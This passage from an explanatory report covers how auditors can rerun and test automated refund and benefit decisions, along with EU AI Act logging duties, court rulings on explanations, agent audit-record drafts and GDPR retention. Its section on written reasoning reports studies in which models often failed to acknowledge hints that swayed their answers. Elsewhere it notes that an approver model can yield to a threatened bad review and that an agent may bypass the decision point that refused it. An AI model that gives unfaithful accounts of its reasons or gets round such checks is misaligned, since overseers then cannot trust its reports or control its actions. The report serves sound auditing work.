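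Both methods require a copy of the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can check an open model, but for a closed one, the provider would have to run the check or give an auditor access. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the model secret, but it is far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. At that rate, proving a ten-token verdict would take more than seven hours. Attested hardware, as in Bicakci's proposal for grant applications, is a more practical way to tie an output to a closed model.

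### Finding what in the input made the difference

Suppose the company had saved everything, and an exact rerun on order 7402 returned "allow". The auditor would know that this model gives this answer to this message. The finance department might still ask whether the model returned "allow" because the hospital stay explained the delay or because of the threat of a bad review. The rerun can't show which, because both were in the message each time.

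To separate them, the auditor can change one part of the message and leave everything else the same, as with the facts that version 12 used. Because the model's verdict can vary, each version needs many runs. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Message given to the model | "Allow" in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 46 |
| Same content in different words | 44 |
| Without the hospital stay | 41 |
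| Without the threat of a bad review | 9 |

In this case, the threat had much more effect than the hospital stay, so the model was not applying the policy as the company intended. The reworded message is a control. Without it, the auditor might attribute a changed decision to the missing threat when any rewording would have caused it. In Yagubyan's experiments, rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of the cases tested. A deterministic server doesn't remove this problem, since any edit changes the scores slightly and could change a close decision.

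Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If the hospital stay and the threat were each enough on their own to get a refund, removing only one would make no difference, and the auditor might conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would reveal the effect. A message with ten details has 1,024 possible combinations of details kept and removed, so the auditor has to choose which are worth testing.

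The test is harder for an agent that takes many steps, because changing the customer's first message may lead the agent to look up a different order or call a tool that has no saved result. NovaFabric's experimental replay partly handles this by letting an auditor change a model's reply, which the rerun program then receives and acts on. But changing a tool's result alters only the record that the replay produces, so the auditor could not use the replay to find out what the agent would have done if the fraud service had returned a flag.

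### Whether a model's written reasons are its real ones

The model's own explanation can be misleading, though reading it is much easier than rerunning the model. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and the approver might have written that the customer's hospital stay made the delay unavoidable. But in the invented results above, removing the hospital stay made little difference.

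Researchers test written reasoning in a similar way. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favors a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

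Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint across 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the hints that had changed their answers. Training and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The average was 53.9 percent when the hint was the user's opinion, which gives little reason to trust an approver's account of how it responded to pressure from a customer.

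In a keyword search, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their thinking text and about 28.6 percent of their final answers. A company that saves only the final answer may therefore be discarding the more informative part of the record.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models ran on a hosted service, where answers can vary even at temperature 0, so some answers may have changed without the hint having any influence for the model to acknowledge. Exam questions with planted hints are also quite different from refund requests.

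If the approver's thinking text mentions avoiding a bad review, the auditor has good reason to test that part of the message first. If the text mentions only the hospital stay, the auditor should still rerun the approver on the message without the threat of a bad review, because the threat can influence the decision without appearing in the thinking text.

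## What courts, laws and draft standards accept as an answer

The law may require a company to keep records of an automated decision, explain it to the person affected, or give that person a way to check the result. A company can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. If it tells a customer that her order was too old for a refund, it has explained the decision, but she can't check it without the order date the company used and the limit it applied. European legislation mostly requires records and explanations. In 2017, a court in Texas and another in the Netherlands went further and considered whether people could check the result.

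### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its logging duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as deciding who receives public benefits, scoring people's credit and selecting job applicants. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would probably fall under neither. The Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. People wrote all of version 12's conditions, so it may not even meet that definition. Suppose instead that a city uses a machine-learning system, new on the market in 2028, to decide applications for housing benefit.

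Article 12 of the Act requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after its sale, and monitor its operation. A log of errors, updates and refusal rates might serve all these purposes without containing the income figure that led the city to refuse one applicant.

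The article lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with a police database. The logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could repeat the search with the matching image but might get a different result, because the list does not include the software version or how similar two faces had to be to count as a match, and the police may have changed the database since. The list also does not require the image if the system failed to recognise someone.

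Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The city could meet the article's requirements and still be unable to show that an official had reviewed every refusal. *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard on record-keeping under the Act, is organised around the article's purposes and its four items for biometric systems.

The Act also requires providers, the companies that develop or sell a system, and deployers, the organisations that use it, to keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. The rules for providers are in *Article 19* (activeMind.legal's copy), and those for deployers are in *Article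 26* (the AI Act Service Desk's edition).

Six months is short for a legal dispute. If the city refused an application on 10 January 2028 and kept the log only for the minimum period, it could delete the log in July, perhaps before the applicant's appeal reached a court. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. It can order a company to retain data, but that doesn't help if the company has already deleted the log.

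For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also copy records, question staff to get an explanation, and check that explanation by demanding access to the system and appointing independent experts. The Act entitles people affected by a decision to much less.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

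If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the city's system had come onto the market in 2027, the city could have had until that 2030 deadline. A bank that began using a credit-scoring system in 2027 might never have to meet the Act's logging duties, provided the design didn't change significantly.

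Companies that get their legal information from technical documents may miss such changes. The March version of Sharif's draft standard for agents' logs gives August 2026 as the starting date. It also describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the adopted text does not require this.

### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

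The city could probably satisfy this by explaining that its system had estimated the household's income, that the estimate exceeded the limit, and that an official had relied on it. Article 86 does not expressly entitle the applicant to the log or to a rerun. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, the housing applicant would need at least the actual figures for the estimated income and the limit, since without them she could not tell whether the city had made a mistake.

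It is unclear whether people can already use this right. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the postponement left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, except for provisions with dates of their own. Article 86 is not among the postponed sections, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply.

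Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

### What counts as meaningful information

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the operator relied on a negative automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the rating. The dispute led a Vienna court to ask the EU's highest court, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), what "meaningful information" includes, how to verify its accuracy and how to protect trade secrets.

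The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied". The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that a company could describe how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

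If a company has saved the inputs and the old policy, an auditor can rerun the refund decision with a different order date and get the kind of comparison the Court described. The company could then tell a customer, "We refused because your order was 41 days old. At 29 days, we would have paid." Without those records, it might have to guess what its program would have done.

For a rule like version 12, such an explanation almost lets a customer check the decision, because if she knows the limit and the order date, she can count the days herself. CK could not check a credit rating this way when it combined many factors in a secret formula. If Dun & Bradstreet said that a longer address history would have improved the rating, CK would have to trust the company or find someone with access to the formula.

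Under the Court's ruling on trade secrets, a company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot refuse access in every case that involves a trade secret. A judge might therefore examine the formula while CK received only an explanation. A zero-knowledge proof could show CK that the company had applied the formula it had committed to, and to the right data, but the ruling does not require one.

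The ruling establishes that an algorithm alone is not an adequate explanation, but it does not mean that people can never obtain the algorithm. A customer's expert might need a formula that is useless to most customers.

The GDPR right applies to decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Whether refusing a refund is significant enough depends on the case, but the dispute over CK's phone contract shows that the sums involved can be small.

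### Results that people could not check

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from their students' test results. A teacher with low scores could lose their job. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the district or the teachers.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers argued that the district was violating their right to due process because they could not verify their scores. The district conceded that nobody could verify a score independently, but said the Constitution did not require teachers to be able to replicate it to the last decimal place. The federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed the claim to proceed. He reasoned that mistakes in the data or the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to make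 sure it was right.

Smith drew on a 1982 appeal ruling about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests. The laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. Similarly, if the saved inputs to an automated decision are destroyed, the person affected can no longer have anyone rerun the decision.

The Houston ruling was not a final victory for the teachers. Smith rejected their other constitutional claims, and he did not find that any score was wrong or order SAS to disclose its algorithms. In his view, if a public body violates due process by using a secret algorithm, the remedy is to stop using it and leave the trade secret intact. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores while nobody could verify them.

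The case concerned public employees with a constitutionally protected interest in keeping their jobs. A customer has no equivalent claim when a private company refuses a refund.

In May 2017, the Dutch Council of State, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, considered challenges by environmental groups to permits for farms and other projects. Dutch authorities had granted the permits using a program called AERIUS, which calculated how much nitrogen the projects would deposit on protected nature areas. The Council warned that people who could not see the choices, data and assumptions in such a program would be at a disadvantage against the government in court.

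It held that the responsible ministers had to disclose those choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and without being asked. People had to be able to assess them, or have an expert do so, and to challenge the resulting decision with reasons. This duty to disclose does not give people a right to have the calculation rerun, but an expert with the full data and assumptions might be able to repeat it or show that one assumption had changed the outcome.

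In that ruling, the Council referred questions about EU nature law to the EU's Court of Justice and did not strike down the nitrogen programme. In 2019 the Council ruled that the authorities could not use the programme as a basis for permits. It based that decision on nature protection, not on a lack of transparency about the software.

Both courts looked at whether the affected people could find an error, whereas the EU Court in CK's case looked mainly at whether the person could understand the decision. An explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong. A teacher might understand that her students had improved less than expected, but to check this she would need to know how SAS calculated the expected improvement, and probably the test results of many other teachers' students.

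### Draft standards for agents' records

Engineers are drafting standards for the records that AI agents leave. Many of these engineers work through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires after six months unless the author renews it. A draft creates no legal duties, even if it contains the word "MUST".

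An IETF working group has adopted AIMS, the draft on agents' identity that Zhao examined, which puts it further along than most drafts. AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. Under the draft, a confirmation in an agent's own interface is not authorization by itself. But each organisation chooses its own policy and the criteria for judging whether the agent complied, so following AIMS would not settle whether a refund met version 12.

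Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), a September revision of their earlier proposal, describes records that link a user's request to what several agents then did. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

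In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the user's software, the agents and the outside services each record their own part, and a shared identifier connects the records. An auditor could then find where "cheap" became "business class" without rerunning the agents. The two submitted the draft as individuals, and this version expires on 11 March 2027.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) proposes recording decisions as well as actions. Under the proposal, a decision point signs a record of every verdict and protects refusals as carefully as approvals. It also creates a record when a request starts waiting for something, such as a manager's approval. If no further record follows, an auditor can see that the request was still waiting, but not whether anyone was working on it.

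A recorded "deny" does not prove that the refund was stopped, because the agent may be able to bypass the decision point. The proposal therefore requires each record to show whether the component that made the decision also enforced it.

The draft also distinguishes records that agree from records that establish the order of events. Suppose the decision record and the payment service's record both show a $450 refund for order 7316. An employee could have paid the refund first and created the approval afterwards, and the amounts would still match. Timestamps help only if the auditor can trust the clocks of both systems.

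The decision point can generate an unpredictable code with each approval to establish, without relying on clocks, that the approval came before the payment. The payment service pays only if it receives the code, accepts each code only once, and saves it with the payment. Because the code did not exist before the decision, the payment must have come later. The code also needs a time limit, or the agent could use a genuine approval months after the facts had changed.

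Bradley B requires a record to be labelled "correspondence-only" when neither a code nor trustworthy external timestamps establish the order. The record must also state whether the system signed it when making the decision or when someone later retrieved it, because a signature added at retrieval shows only what the database contained then. These labels would help an auditor avoid reading too much into matching records. But the draft does not require a decision record to contain the policy version or the facts behind the verdict, so a company could follow it and still be unable to rerun the decision. The IETF has not adopted this draft either, and the current version expires on 14 February 2027.

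Sharif's format has an optional field for the policy behind a decision. The March version expired on 29 September, before the November revision that Shaw describes. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have also been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems. It reached the draft stage in 2025.

### Saving inputs and protecting privacy

Rerunning a decision requires the exact inputs, which often include personal data. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as necessary. People can ask the company to erase their data, but it may refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. The European Union left these rules in place when it amended the AI Act. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection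 law provides otherwise.

The conflict is minor for version 12, which needs only an amount, two dates and a fraud flag. It is much more serious for order 7402, where a language model approved a late refund after reading the customer's message. An exact rerun requires the whole message, including her statement that she had been in hospital, and the GDPR protects health information more strictly than most personal data. If the company replaced "hospital" with "personal reasons", the rerun would use a different message and might produce a different verdict.

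Sharif proposes storing fingerprints of the inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. For a refund, the log would contain the name of the refund tool and a fingerprint of the amount and order number. An auditor would still need the original values for a rerun. An outsider could guess simple values from their fingerprints unless the company had mixed in a secret random value, which the auditor would then also need.

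Deleting an entry from a hash chain is also difficult because the next entry contains the deleted entry's fingerprint. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", a record that replaces the deleted content and preserves the chain. An auditor can see that an entry existed but can no longer read what it said. To tell a lawful erasure from an attempt to hide a bad decision, the auditor would need evidence of who ordered the deletion and on what grounds.

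A company can combine several methods, each of which limits what an auditor can do later:

| Method | Benefit for privacy | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Save only the facts the rule uses | The record leaves out messages and other unnecessary details | The auditor cannot check whether the agent misread the request, or test a policy that uses other facts |
| Replace names with codes and store the key separately | People who rerun decisions do not see whose they are | The auditor needs the key to compare the record with the fraud team's or the payment service's |
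| Keep fingerprints in the log and the data in a separate store | The company can erase the data without breaking the chain | After erasure, the auditor cannot rerun the decision |
| Encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key on erasure | Backup copies become unreadable too | The auditor loses the inputs and has to trust that no copy of the key remains |
| Have an outsider rerun the decision and sign the result before erasure | The company can delete the inputs sooner | Later auditors have to trust that result and cannot try different inputs |

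The GDPR still applies after a company replaces names with codes, because the company can use the key to identify people. Encryption helps only if the company can destroy the right key without destroying evidence about everyone else. Whoever controls the keys can also make an embarrassing record unreadable, so a company should not let the team that made the decision delete the record's key on its own.

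Erasure can also harm the person it is meant to protect. If the company deletes the hospital message after refusing a refund, the customer may be unable to show that the model failed to account for it. Under the GDPR, someone who needs their data for a legal claim can ask the company to restrict how it uses the data instead of erasing them. The company would then keep the message for the dispute but would need the customer's consent to use it for other purposes, such as testing its next policy.

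The retention period therefore has to reflect both how long people have to bring a claim and how sensitive the data are. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. If customers had two years to dispute a refund, a company that deleted its inputs after six months could not rerun the decision during the remaining eighteen. For the full two years, it could keep the few values that version 12 needs. It could restrict access to customers' messages and delete them sooner unless someone had raised a dispute.
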